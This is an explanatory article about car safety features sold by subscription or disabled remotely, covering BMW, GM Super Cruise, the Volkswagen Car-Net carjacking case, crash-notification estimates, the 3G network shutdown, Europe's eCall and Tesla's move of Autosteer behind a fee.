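# Safety features sold by subscription or switched off remotely after sale

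## How a seller can change a safety function after the sale

Cars, medical devices, protective clothing and online services increasingly have safety functions that run on software, and the company that sold them often keeps control of that software. The company can charge a monthly fee for a function, change it, or switch it off remotely. If the company shuts down a server, or a phone network closes, the functions that depend on it stop working.

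*Buying tech upgrades for your car*, in CAR magazine, describes what happened when the writer pressed the high-beam assist button in a BMW 5-series at night. The function dips the headlights when another vehicle is near. The car had the necessary components, but the display read "function acquirable", and BMW wanted £160 to turn the function on. The version listed on the *High Beam Assistant* page of BMW's UK online shop uses a camera on the interior mirror to detect oncoming headlights from up to 700 metres away.

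All the car lacked was an *entitlement*: a record, on the product or on the seller's server, of which functions this customer may use.

### From the parts to a working function

In older cars, each function had its own small computer, with software tied to that unit, and a maker added a capability by adding another unit. Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou (2026), in *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle*, put the number of units at over 100 in the most advanced cars. Newer designs give control to a central computer and separate the software from the parts, so a maker can add a function later without changing the hardware. A maker can also build every car with the same hardware. Mercedes told CAR magazine that it meant to give every new S-Class the same technical components and let buyers choose the software they wanted. One part can also serve several functions. BMW Group's Drive Recorder,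 which it sells as a later addition, films through the cameras already installed for driver assistance.

The entitlement check determines which of these functions run. *Secure Feature Activation* (Schramm and Wolf, 2009) describes functions that are installed in the car but stay off until it receives a valid code. The driver could type in the code, a workshop could load it through the diagnostic port, or the manufacturer could send it by radio. The paper's examples include navigation maps and speech control, and it distinguishes paying per use from activating a function once and keeping it permanently.

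The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, has designed a fuller version. A tamper-resistant chip in the car holds one secret key for each function, and the function works only when the chip releases its key for use. The driver's phone requests this by presenting a policy, a set of conditions digitally signed by the seller's server. The chip checks the signature and then the conditions, which may specify a particular user, an end date, or the current value of a counter inside the car. These checks don't need a network connection because the phone downloaded the policy earlier. To cancel a right early, the server raises the counter in the car, and policies that require the old value no longer work. The group tested this with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, in place of the car's control unit, so production cars may well work differently.

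A car with a valid entitlement may still need to receive the function's software. An *over-the-air update* delivers it through a network, without a workshop visit. According to Porsche, the owner of an electric Taycan from model years 2020 to 2024 buys the function in an online store, checks that the car has a data connection and that its privacy mode is off, parks, sets the parking brake, gets out and locks the doors. During the installation, the car will not start and the owner cannot cancel the process. When a monthly contract ends, the car removes the function automatically, which also requires the parking brake to be set and a data connection.

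Some functions depend partly on services outside the product. GM's Super Cruise, a hands-free driving system, uses a live data link to determine the car's exact position and download new maps. On its question-and-answer page *Super Cruise*, OnStar, GM's connected-services brand, gives this link as its reason for requiring a paid plan after the first three years. Automatic crash notification, in which a car calls for emergency help after a crash and sends its location, also needs a phone network and someone to answer the call.

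If contact or payment stops, the effect depends on what the function needs. The hardware stays in the car. A permanent entitlement stored in the car should keep working without contact, while one with an end date expires by the car's own clock unless the seller renews it. A car that misses updates keeps running its old software, including any faults the seller has since fixed in other cars. A function that needs a server stops when the connection does, even if the customer has paid.

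GM's Super Cruise depends on current maps, a working data connection and an active subscription. According to GM TechLink's *Updating the Super Cruise Digital Map Module*, the car checks for a new map every six hours, and the driver cannot refuse an update. After seven months without one, the car disables Super Cruise and shows a message that it needs service. The maps are supposed to arrive even if the owner has no data plan, but GM's service bulletin *Super Cruise Unavailable* (2025) traces one failure to a radio fault that shut off the car's Wi-Fi when the data plan expired, which blocked new maps. A later GM bulletin describes Cadillacs, Chevrolets and GMCs, mostly from model years 2025 and 2026, that intermittently showed a "Subscription Required" message to customers with an active plan, so a customer could lose the function despite paying on time. GM's engineers were still looking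 for the cause when the bulletin was issued.

Such products are usually called *tethered*. *The Tethered Economy*, a law review article by Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski, applies the word to products that stay linked to their seller. In the stricter sense that matters for safety, a tethered product needs continued contact with its seller to keep working as sold. Super Cruise fits that description, but a high-beam assistant bought outright hardly does.

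### Five events that change a function

In *withholding at sale*, the parts are present but the function is off until someone pays, as happened to the CAR writer. Audi's *Functions on demand* offers a similar choice on the electric e-tron, whose owners can pay to turn their LED headlights into Matrix LED headlights with automatic high beam.

*Withdrawal at a lapse* comes later, when a subscription or free trial ends (the *lapse*) and the functions tied to it may stop. Audi's bookings expire automatically if the customer does not extend them. Morris (2022) reported in *BMW jumps into microtransactions*, published in Fortune, that BMW began selling high-beam assist in South Korea for $8 a month and heated seats for $18, and switched both on and off over the air. A driver who loses a function this way may have come to rely on it, unlike a driver who never bought it.

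*Removal at a change of owner* depends on whether the right to use the function is tied to the car or to a person. BMW told CAR magazine that its one-time high-beam purchase goes with the car to the next owner. Porsche's one-time purchases also stay for the life of the car. But a Porsche owner who pays monthly has to cancel the contract when selling, and the car loses the function when the contract ends, so a buyer may test-drive a car with a function that it loses a few weeks later. Shapiro and Forelle (2024), in *Driving into a Paywall*, point out that a manufacturer could also reset a paid upgrade after a lender repossesses the car.

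*Alteration by update* leaves the function in place but changes what it does. Auto Express reported that a Volkswagen update improved the camera's image processing in its electric ID. models, so that the emergency brake reacts faster. An update can also make a function worse. *Tethered Durable Goods and Installed Base Degradation via Software Updates* (Shankar, 2024) analyses when a monopolist would choose to degrade or retire the products it has already sold as it brings out a new one. This is economic theory about a seller's incentives, not evidence that any carmaker has done this to a safety function.

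*Loss by closure* happens when the server, network or company that a safety function depends on shuts down. No one has to decide to cut off a particular customer. In 2002 the US government decided to let phone companies shut their analog networks after 18 February 2008. HeraldNet's *Some OnStar users could lose their service* reported that about 500,000 OnStar-equipped cars used those networks. OnStar stopped supporting analog equipment at the end of 2007. A US regulator's notice to owners, *Attention OnStar Service Customers*, said that some cars could be upgraded but that analog-only cars, generally those older than the 2003 models, could not. Owners of analog-only cars lost crash notification even if they were willing to pay for it. A seller can limit uncertainty about closure by committing to a *support period*, a stated time for which it will keep a product's software working and secure.

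*Remote deactivation* is a broader term for switching off a function or a whole product from a distance for any reason, such as a lapse, a missed loan payment, a theft or a safety defect.

### Which functions bear on safety

A *safety-relevant function* prevents an injury, makes one less severe, or brings help after one. This definition is broad, and the case for including some functions is stronger than for others.

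US law requires some safety features. Mueller notes in *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), that new vehicles have in effect had to carry rearview cameras since May 2018. In 2024 the US road safety regulator finalised a rule requiring *automatic emergency braking*, which brakes without the driver when a collision is imminent, on nearly all new light vehicles from September 2029. It has since proposed delaying the requirement until 2031.

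Crash data also support other functions, whether or not a law requires them. Mueller reports that emergency braking combined with a forward collision warning cut rear-end crashes in half, while the warning alone cut them by 27%. Braking systems that recognise pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%, and blind spot detection reduced lane-change crashes by 14%.

Automatic crash notification helps only after a crash, when the people in the car may be unable to call for help or say where they are.

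Then there are functions that mainly make driving more pleasant, such as heated seats or starting the engine from a phone.

The borders between these groups are disputed, partly because sellers put the same function in different groups. BMW lists high-beam assist under "Driving assist & Safety" in its South African shop, where customers can book functions for anything from a month to a lifetime. Its UK page promises "enhanced safety on dark roads". In the South Korean launch, the function appeared on a price list with the heated steering wheel. Shapiro and Forelle complain that carmakers market automatic steering, high-beam management and similar features as ways to reduce deaths while putting them behind a paywall.

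The evidence can also contradict the marketing. *Lane centering*, which sounds like a safety function, is steering assistance that keeps a car in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. Tesla calls its version Autosteer. Researchers use the term partial automation for lane centering combined with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. IIHS (2024) looked at police-reported crashes of Nissan Rogues in 17 states and at first found that cars with warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with no crash avoidance features, while cars that also had Nissan's partial automation had 62% fewer.

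But the extra benefit was as large on slow roads, where lane centering hardly works, as on fast ones, and it was greatest in the dark. Cars with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights, which probably explains much of the gap. The institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The cars were five to eleven years old, so newer systems could do better, and the data did not record whether the system was on at the time of the crash. In a more recent overview, Mueller still finds no crash reduction beyond that of ordinary crash avoidance features.

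Better headlights are linked to fewer night-time crashes, though they look like an ordinary comfort upgrade. According to IIHS's *Headlight complaints abound, but glare-related crashes haven't increased*, vehicles with headlights rated good for visibility have 19% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than vehicles with poor headlights, and 23% fewer night-time crashes with pedestrians. Audi rents out a headlight upgrade for a set term. Its standard headlights may already be good, however, so these comparisons between good and poor headlights don't show how letting the rental expire affects crash risk.

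An optional function can also become standard over time. Electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control of a skidding car, first appeared in the United States as an extra on 1995 models and was standard on every new model by the 2017 model year. Habit may also lead drivers to depend on functions with no proven benefit. Mueller cites research in which regular users of partial automation often had a false sense of security about what it could do. A driver who relies on a system in this way could be at risk when it is suddenly unavailable.

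### From OnStar to AI services

Monthly charges for car safety are older than software updates. GM launched OnStar in 1996, and Shapiro and Forelle count it as the first product to use vehicle telematics, which is communication between a car and a remote centre. When the airbags went off, the car contacted an operator, who asked through the stereo speakers whether everyone was all right and sent an emergency team if nobody answered. The Christian Science Monitor's *Big Brother's Watching, And Helping Drivers* (1997) gives the price in that year's Cadillacs as $895 plus installation and $22.50 a month. In 2008 OnStar added a way for its staff to slow down a stolen car remotely.

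OnStar linked the car to a service but left the car itself much as the factory had built it. Tesla began changing cars after sale on a large scale. *Tesla introduces Autopilot Version 7.0* (Bowers, 2015) recounts that the company began fitting the Model S with a radar, a camera and 12 ultrasonic sensors in October 2014, well before the software existed to make full use of them. On 14 October 2015 Tesla released that software over the air to as many as 60,000 owners, allowing their cars to steer themselves within a motorway lane, according to CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla's Autopilot mode is here* (2015). Tesla has since changed the pricing of those functions several times.

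Older carmakers followed, and since 2019 BMW Group has been able to modify every line of code in its vehicles remotely. One free upgrade, which included changes to driver assistance and safety features, went to about 3.8 million of them. Remote updates made it easy to sell functions by the month, which carmakers did partly for the steady income. Porsche stopped offering new monthly contracts for its Taycan functions in September 2024. Ford still sells its hands-free system, BlueCruise, for $49.99 a month, $495 a year or $2,495 once, according to Motor1's *You Bought The Car. Why Are You Still Paying For Subscriptions?*.

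AI services such as chat assistants run on the provider's servers, and the customer has only an account. Their safety features are *safeguards*, which are rules, filters, settings or trained behaviours intended to prevent harm from the system's use. Providers update their services every few weeks, and a change to a safeguard can reach every customer at once without customers having to do anything.

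## Crash alerts and vehicle location: the Volkswagen case and the end of 3G

Automatic crash notification and stolen-vehicle tracking both use a mobile modem in the car, a satellite receiver that gives its position, and usually a company that answers calls from the car or the police. US carmakers often sell the two in one subscription, and both can stop if the subscription lapses or the phone network closes. US phone companies shut down their 3G networks in 2022, and in February 2023 an expired free trial delayed police in Illinois who were looking for a stolen car with a toddler inside.

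### The carjacking in Libertyville

At about 3:35 pm on 23 February 2023, Taylor Shepherd arrived home near Libertyville, Illinois, in her 2021 Volkswagen Atlas. She took one child into the house and came back for her two-year-old son, Isaiah. A BMW pulled into the driveway, and a man got out, beat her to the ground and drove off in the Atlas with Isaiah inside, running her over. She was four months pregnant, and her pelvis was broken in four places, but she managed to call 911.

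The Atlas had Car-Net, Volkswagen's connected-car service, which can report a car's location. A sheriff's deputy called and asked for the location. *Atlas Shrugged* (Harper's Magazine, 2024) reprints the part of the family's legal complaint that describes the call. According to the complaint, the representative confirmed that the car had Car-Net and that its location was available, but said the free trial had expired and he wanted $150 first. The deputy told him that the car contained an abducted two-year-old and that the situation was "life-or-death". The representative replied that requiring payment first was company policy, with no exceptions.

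The detective then had to get a credit card number and call back, the sheriff's office told ABC7 Chicago (*Volkswagen announces Car-Net changes after Libertyville car theft with child inside*, 2023). Shepherd's father supplied the card, according to Fox 32 Chicago (*Illinois family couldn't get GPS data for carjacked vehicle with son inside*).

By then the thieves had let Isaiah go. Ward reported in *Ill. sheriff's office pays $150 for Volkswagen location service* that about 16 minutes after police reached the house, the thieves drove both cars into the parking lot of a business in Waukegan and left the boy there. Someone at the business saw this, called 911 and got him before he could wander onto a busy road. He was unhurt.

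Accounts of the delay differ, partly because they measure different things. The sheriff's deputy chief, Christopher Covelli, spoke of "16 minutes of hell", roughly the time it took to find Isaiah. Taylor (2023), in *Volkswagen's car tracking firm demanded $150 to renew expired subscription*, wrote that the payment took 30 minutes. Law & Crime's *'Profits over people'*, which summarises the lawsuit, gives a delay of 40 minutes, with the payment made by 4:25 pm and the Atlas found at 4:46. If those times are right, the location could have led police to the empty car. But ABC7 Chicago reported that deputies had already found both the boy and the car when the data arrived, and Covelli called the information "worthless" for finding the child. The refusal probably made no difference to how the kidnapping ended, but only because the thieves happened to abandon the boy quickly, next to someone who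 was paying attention.

### Volkswagen's explanation and the lawsuit

Volkswagen's spokesman said that an outside company ran Car-Net's support service and had a procedure for emergency requests from police, which it had followed successfully before. He said there had been "a serious breach of the process" in this case, but did not explain why.

The representative told the deputy that company policy required payment, while Volkswagen maintains that its policy was the opposite. The family's lawsuit partly adopts Volkswagen's version, accusing the company of violating its own procedures for emergency police requests and of failing to pass the request to a supervisor. If that version is right, an exception existed, but the representative either did not know about it or did not use it. Covelli said that most manufacturers hand over a location once police confirm that the request is urgent.

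On 7 March 2023, twelve days after the carjacking, Volkswagen announced five free years of Car-Net for all vehicles from model years 2020 to 2023. Consumer Reports' *Cars That Come With Free Automatic Crash Notification* later listed the offer as a five-year trial on most Volkswagens from 2020 onwards, followed by a charge of $159 a year. An owner who doesn't renew after the five years is in the same position as Shepherd was, and depends on the emergency procedure working.

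The family sued Volkswagen and Verizon Connect in an Illinois state court in November 2023, seeking more than $50,000 for negligence and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The docket in Justia's *Shepherd et al v. Volkswagen Group of America, Inc* (2023) shows that Volkswagen moved the case to federal court that December. The family dropped Verizon Connect in February 2024 and filed an amended complaint. Almost two years after the carjacking, the sheriff's office charged two 19-year-olds who had been juveniles at the time. The lawsuit was still pending then, CBS News' *Woman suing Volkswagen for not tracking car* reported. Shepherd's lawyer said one aim of the suit was to change Volkswagen's policy. Volkswagen would not comment on the litigation but said it still offered its connected emergency services for free.

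### How a car calls for help

Car-Net also includes automatic crash notification, which more drivers are likely to need than a way to track a kidnapper. Lee, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe the technology in *Advanced Automatic Collision Notification Research Report*, written for the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The system typically activates when an airbag fires or the car's speed changes abruptly by 15 mph or more. A modem, with its own battery in case the crash cuts the main power, places a voice call and sends the car's position, make and model.

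In many US systems, the call goes to a centre that works for the carmaker, such as OnStar's, and an operator there contacts the local 911 centre. Other systems call 911 directly. Ford, Mazda and Tesla place the call through the driver's phone over Bluetooth instead of using a built-in connection. This costs the driver nothing extra but works only if the phone is in the car, switched on, paired and undamaged by the crash.

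When NHTSA crashed a 2016 Chevrolet Malibu in a test, the OnStar call began about five seconds after the impact, and the operator stayed on the line for about 50 seconds until the laboratory staff said everything was fine. The agency's proposed test procedure requires the laboratory to first activate a subscription account with the service provider, because earlier tests had shown that the account should be active before the crash.

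Eileen Bulger, a trauma surgeon in Seattle, told Consumer Reports about a patient who could not call for help after her car went off the road and down a ravine. No one found her for eight days, and she was badly dehydrated but survived.

### Where the figure of 700 lives comes from

Consumer Reports cites an NHTSA estimate that crash-alert technology could save more than 700 lives a year. That figure is the top of a range of 360 to 721, and it applies to an advanced version that also predicts how badly the occupants are hurt, so that ambulance crews can take the most seriously injured straight to a trauma centre.

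Lee and colleagues started with the 21,934 people who died in cars and other light vehicles in an average year between 2009 and 2015. They subtracted the 28% who died instantly and the 3% whose crashes were too mild to trigger a call. They then subtracted 55% of the remainder, because they estimated that 55% of model year 2016 vehicles already had some form of crash notification. That left 6,893 deaths in which a faster call might have helped.

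Notifying emergency services faster improves survival only slightly on average. In fatal crashes, emergency services learned of the crash after an average of six minutes and arrived after 16 minutes. Notification within one or two minutes raises survival by 1% to 2%, equivalent to between 46 and 138 lives a year.

Most of the estimated benefit comes from the choice of hospital. Between 1,495 and 2,330 of the people who died had injuries that looked survivable, a trauma centre within reach, and no obvious signs that would have sent them there anyway. Treatment at a trauma centre rather than an ordinary hospital cuts deaths by 21% to 25%, which would save 314 to 583 lives a year in this group. Adding the two effects gives the published range.

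Even the low end would require every car to have the advanced system, every crash to happen within mobile coverage, and ambulance crews to act on every prediction. The researchers also assumed software that catches 90% of severe injuries. Their own model caught 26% at the risk threshold that US health authorities recommended. Catching 90% would require a much lower threshold, which would send more people with minor injuries to trauma centres. An earlier study estimated that quicker notification alone would save 177 to 244 lives a year, but according to *Estimate of mortality reduction with implementation of advanced automatic collision notification* (2017), a journal version of the same research, that figure ignored how many cars already had the technology.

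These numbers don't measure what happens when people stop paying. Lee and colleagues had no data on subscriptions, so they counted a car with the hardware as equipped whether or not its owner subscribed. Nobody knew what share of owners kept the service after a free trial. If many let it lapse, making it free would save some lives that the estimate leaves out, though the number is unknown.

Fleetpoint's *Advanced Automatic Collision Notification could save thousands of lives* (2026) reported a much higher estimate in January 2026, from a white paper by Intrado and the consultancy SBD Automotive. According to the white paper, automatic collision notification could prevent more than 2,129 deaths a year, or 13.2% of US road deaths. Those numbers imply a total of only about 16,000 deaths, far fewer than NHTSA records in light vehicles alone, so the percentage must refer to a narrower group. Intrado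 also sells emergency communications technology, which gives it a commercial interest in the estimate.

### What carmakers charge

Terms vary considerably in the Consumer Reports list, which is current as of August 2024. Many brands offer the service only on some models, and prices often cover a bundle that includes roadside assistance or remote unlocking.

| Free period | Brands | Listed price afterwards |
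|---|---|---|
| No stated end | Audi, BMW, Genesis, Hyundai, Jaguar, Land Rover, Polestar, Porsche, Volvo | None |
| No stated end, using the driver's phone | Ford, Lincoln, Mazda, Tesla, some Acura and Honda models | None |
| 10 years | Mercedes, Alfa Romeo, Chrysler, Dodge, Fiat, Jeep, Ram, most Lexus and many Toyota models | Ram $14.99 a month, Lexus $8 a month |
| 8 years | Buick, Cadillac, Chevrolet, GMC (from model year 2025) | Not listed |
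| 5 years | Kia, Mitsubishi, Volkswagen | Kia $59 a year, Volkswagen $159 a year |
| 3 years | Subaru | $99.95 a year |
| 1 year | Infiniti, Honda's built-in version, Toyota 4Runner, GR86 and Sienna | Infiniti $8 a month, Honda $89 a year, Toyota $80 a year |
| 6 months | Nissan | $8 a month |

The differences don't follow the price of the car. Toyota gave Corolla buyers ten years and buyers of the Sienna, its minivan, one year.

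GM made the biggest change. It had charged more than any other maker, $39.99 a month or about $480 a year. In February 2024 it announced that every Buick, Cadillac, Chevrolet and GMC from model year 2025 would come with eight free years of the service, which pass to the next owner if the car is sold. Asked why it stopped at eight, a spokesperson said mobile networks can change over time. Hyundai also made the service free and said Consumer Reports' work had played a part in the decision. Tesla, which had never offered crash notification, added it in a software update in late 2023.

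Alex Knizek, who manages car testing at Consumer Reports, argues that carmakers could easily separate crash notification from the paid extras, since most new cars already have the mobile hardware. The organisation has pressed since 2018 for free crash alerts on all new cars, one of several proposals for a minimum set of free safety features. The law has not required this so far, and even New York's 2026 law on vehicle subscriptions exempts telematics.

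### The 3G closure

A paid subscription did not help owners whose cars could connect only to 3G. AT&T switched off its 3G network in February 2022, and other carriers followed. The closure of analog networks had cut off older OnStar cars in 2008, but on a smaller scale. Consumer Reports' *3G Wireless Network Shutdown Means Your Car May Lose Automatic Crash Notification* put the number of affected cars in the millions and found that carmakers had relied on 3G in models as recent as 2021.

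Whether a car kept its crash alerts depended mostly on its manufacturer. Nissan and Infiniti cut off many cars, mainly from model years 2013 to 2018, with no upgrade. Toyota and Lexus did the same to cars from 2010 to 2019. Hyundai ended the service on about 22,000 Hyundai and Genesis cars. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram, let some owners buy a new 4G connection for $10 or $30 a month, which provided mobile data and some remote services but not crash alerts.

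GM kept OnStar's crash notification working with an over-the-air update. Honda also had an update, but cars could receive it only over the 3G network that was about to close. Owners who missed the 22 February 2022 deadline needed new hardware costing up to $900. Subaru replaced the hardware for free, but only for drivers with an active subscription.

Toyota told owners in a notice, *3G Network Retirement*, that crash notification, the emergency button and the stolen-vehicle locator would stop working on 1 November 2022. It offered no retrofit, refunded the unused part of any paid subscription and blamed "factors beyond our control". Volkswagen's Car-Net stopped working in affected cars in February 2022. Owners of 2014 to 2016 models could then pay $295 for an add-on system from another company. Volkswagen told owners of 2017 to 2019 models that they might qualify for new hardware, though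 a shortage of parts could delay it.

Phone companies decided to close 3G, as Toyota says, but Toyota chose to use 3G modems. Mitsubishi had never used 3G, and its spokesperson told Consumer Reports, "We foresaw this time coming and designed around it." Roger Lanctot, an industry analyst, blamed carmakers' habit of buying the cheapest connection they could find.

Owners made much the same argument in court. George Schwarz, who had bought a 2016 Nissan Maxima and a 2017 Murano, sued Nissan after calling its customer service lines more than 20 times, according to *Nissan 3G Shutdown Causes Class Action Lawsuit*. His lawyers point out that AT&T launched 4G in September 2011 and announced in February 2019 that it would end 3G. By those dates, Nissan installed 3G modems in his cars about five years after 4G became available, but before AT&T announced the shutdown. The complaint in *Bennett v Toyota*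 (2022) goes further and alleges that Toyota knew the equipment would soon be obsolete.

The suits against BMW and Mercedes were dismissed. The BMW owner had believed that the connection would last for the life of the car, according to *BMW 3G Class Action Lawsuit Dismissed*. BMW asked the court to dismiss the case and to send it to private arbitration, citing BMW Assist subscription papers that it said he had signed. *Mercedes 'mbrace' Class Action Lawsuit Dismissed* reports that two owners sued Mercedes after dealers refused to replace the system for free. The consumer watchdog Truth in Advertising lists two other suits as pending, the Nissan case (*NissanConnect and Infiniti InTouch Services*) and one filed against Toyota in December 2023 (*Lexus and Toyota Vehicles Equipped with 3G*).

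### Europe's compulsory eCall

Since March 2018, EU rules have required carmakers to build a system called eCall permanently into new types of car. After a serious crash, it calls 112, the European emergency number, directly. Lee and colleagues note that this call is free and needs no subscription, though the owner can choose a private service instead. Because the 112 call goes to a public emergency centre, no carmaker's call centre has to check whether the driver has paid. Studies done before the rule took effect estimated that faster calls with more accurate locations would cut road deaths in Europe by 1% to 10%.

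Because eCall is free, it can't lapse with a subscription, but it still needs a mobile network. The original version uses 2G and 3G, which European operators are now closing. The EU has since adopted standards for a version that works over 4G and 5G, which helps buyers of new cars. A car with the older equipment will lose its crash call wherever operators close both networks, unless someone updates or replaces its modem.

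## Tesla's driver assistance: from standard equipment to monthly fee

EU law requires eCall to keep working whether or not the owner pays. No US rule does the same for steering assistance, so each carmaker decides whether to include it in the price, sell it as an extra or charge for it monthly. Tesla has tried all three with Autosteer, its lane-centering feature, in little more than ten years. American buyers of a new Model 3 or Model Y must now pay $99 a month for the car to steer itself, and in November 2026 Tesla began offering a car, the Cybercab, that cannot be driven without a subscription.

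### From option to standard to subscription

Basic Autopilot combines Autosteer with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Tesla's name for adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the car ahead. Tesla first sold Autopilot as an optional extra. From October 2016 it offered a fuller version, Enhanced Autopilot, for $5,000. For another $3,000, buyers could add Full Self-Driving Capability, a package of features most of which did not exist yet.

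In April 2019 Tesla made basic Autopilot standard on every new car and raised the cars' prices. The Model 3 Standard Plus went from $37,500 to $39,500. Autopilot had previously cost $3,000 when bought separately. Buyers still paid for Autosteer, but they paid once, as part of the car's price, and could not lose it by missing a subscription payment.

Tesla began offering Full Self-Driving by monthly subscription in 2021. It charged $99 a month for cars that had Enhanced Autopilot and $199 for cars with basic Autopilot, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's generous FSD subscription cancellation policy is perfect for summer trips*. Tesla later cut the price to $99 for everyone and added "(Supervised)" to the name because the driver still has to watch the road constantly.

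Tesla then cut back the free version. In October 2025 it introduced cheaper Standard trims of the Model 3 and Model Y without Autosteer, and in January 2026 it dropped Autosteer from the other trims too. Stumpf, in *Tesla Removes Autosteer From All Model 3 And Model Y Trims*, noticed that the comparison chart on Tesla's website still listed Autosteer for most trims, but the last page of the order form listed only cruise control and a 30-day trial of Full Self-Driving. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about the change that the subscription price would rise as the software improved. After 14 February Tesla also stopped selling Full Self-Driving outright for $8,000. Edmunds calculated in *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States* that a subscriber reaches $8,000 after nearly 81 months, so a subscriber who keeps a car for longer than about seven years pays more than before,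 even if the price never rises.

Automatic emergency braking, collision and lane departure warnings and adaptive cruise control stayed standard. The change applied to new orders, so existing owners kept Autosteer. Fortune (2026) reported that people who had bought Full Self-Driving also kept it, though it was unclear whether they could transfer it to their next Tesla. According to Edmunds, European buyers still got basic Autopilot with every new car, so the cost of supplying it is very unlikely to have forced Tesla to make the change.

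Stumpf suggests a simpler reason. One part of Musk's $1 trillion pay award depends on ten million active Full Self-Driving subscriptions, and another on 20 million cars delivered. Meeting both targets at once would take about one subscription for every two cars, and Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* describes the actual share as "quite low", well below that level. Stumpf also repeats a YouTuber's claim that a Tesla employee said the company wanted to steer buyers towards the subscription. This claim is hearsay, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

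New owners can let the car steer during a free one-month trial, but they lose the feature when the trial ends unless they pay. Nobody seems to have measured how drivers who had come to rely on it behave in the weeks after they lose it.

### The used Model S that lost its functions

Owners can look up when a trial ends. But in early 2020 an American driver lost functions that he had good reason to think he owned. Jalopnik, a car news site, reported the case that February and identified him only as Alec.

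Alec bought a 2017 Model S from an independent dealer in December 2019. The dealer had bought it at a Tesla auction the month before. Tesla's paperwork for the car listed Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability, which together had cost $8,000 new. The car had both features when the dealer received it, and the dealer advertised it with them.

A few days after the auction, Tesla audited the car's software remotely and decided that nobody had paid for the two packages. A software update in December removed them. Tesla told neither the dealer nor Alec. When Alec complained, customer support said the audit had found some cars, including his, set up with versions of Autopilot their owners had not paid for, and that he could buy the features if he still wanted them. After the story spread, Tesla restored the features and called the removal a miscommunication.

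Tesla offered little defence beyond saying that the audit corrected a mistake. A seller can correct a record that gives a buyer something outside the deal, but this deal included the functions, and Tesla had written the paperwork. The company had two conflicting records of the same car and acted on the one that suited it without asking anyone. Alec got his functions back because a journalist took up his case. A buyer who attracted less attention would have had to argue with customer support while driving a car that did less than the one he had tested.

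Sellers also hold many of the documents that would settle such an argument. Electrek (2026) reported in June that Tesla had added the word "supervised" to purchase agreements for Full Self-Driving signed between 2016 and early 2024. One owner discovered the change when he opened the agreement in his Tesla account to support a refund claim for a package he had bought in August 2019. Other owners could not open their original documents. An owner who saved a copy on the day of purchase is in a much better position to show what the original agreement said.

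### Does lane centering prevent crashes?

Electrek calls Autosteer a basic safety feature. It argues that lane keeping makes drivers less tired and prevents crashes in which a car drifts out of its lane, that Toyota and Honda include it on the Corolla and the Civic, and that Tesla has long told owners they are safer with Autopilot on. Stumpf adds that even the cheapest 2026 Corolla, at under $25,000, has lane centering.

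Research on automatic emergency braking is an example of good evidence for a safety function. Carmakers and the US Department of Transportation pool their data in the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), run by the non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports that the partnership's 2025 study linked records of 98 million vehicles, including their factory-installed equipment, to 21.2 million police crash reports. Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes* reported that the data came from 16 states and covered 168 models built between 2015 and 2023, and that the analysis used about 2.1 million of the crashes.

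PARTS (2025) found that cars with emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The systems also improved, with the reduction rising from 46% in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models. Carmakers have an interest in such results, but IIHS also found that rear-end crashes fell by half. PARTS found only 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside a vehicle, while IIHS found a 27% reduction for pedestrians alone.

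Lane centering has no comparable evidence behind it, although the theory is reasonable. Lane departure prevention steers only once the car is drifting out of its lane, while lane centering should stop the drift from starting and so might prevent more sideswipes and run-off-road crashes. Adaptive cruise control, which is usually paired with lane centering, is associated with longer following distances, less tailgating and fewer lane changes, according to CleanTechnica's (2024) summary of the research.

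The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS that studies insurance claims, examined Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist. In an early bulletin, HLDI concluded that the system was preventing crashes and reducing losses, though it could not tell how. One possibility was that drivers used cruise control more when the car also steered.

A later HLDI analysis did not support that conclusion. Among Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, those with emergency braking and forward collision warning had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, and neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT reduced claims further. But claims data don't record the type of road, as Automotive Dive explains, so they mix motorway crashes, which the system might prevent, with crashes on residential streets, where it was probably off. This could hide a real benefit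 on motorways.

IIHS therefore turned to police reports, which do record the road. Its study compared Rogues that had ProPILOT with Rogues that had only the corresponding crash avoidance feature. These are the differences reported in *Convenience or safety system?*:

| Crash type | Rogues without ProPILOT had | Limited-access roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | Emergency braking | 26% lower with ProPILOT | 43% lower with ProPILOT |
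| Lane departure | Lane departure prevention | 25% lower with ProPILOT | 31% lower with ProPILOT |

Cars with ProPILOT had lower crash rates on motorways, but the gap was wider on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system. The most likely explanation is therefore still that these cars have better headlights. On motorways in the dark, the gap in lane departure crashes grew to 43%. Among the BMWs in the study, from model years 2013 to 2017, those with partial automation did not have significantly lower crash rates than those with lane departure prevention alone.

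How drivers use emergency braking and lane centering also supports Harkey's view that partial automation is a convenience. Emergency braking monitors the road on every trip without any action by the driver. Lane centering works only when the driver has switched it on, mostly on motorways, which are already the safest roads per mile. It also adds a risk if the driver stops paying attention. Tesla recalled Autopilot in 2023 because its checks on driver attention were weak.

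This evidence does not prove that Autosteer is useless, since the studies covered older systems from two other carmakers. They are even less applicable to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also handles traffic lights and turns. Still, on the available evidence, Tesla kept the functions with a proven benefit in every car and moved one without it behind the fee. Electrek is right that a new Model Y comes with less driver assistance than a Corolla, but has not shown that the Model Y will crash more often as a result.

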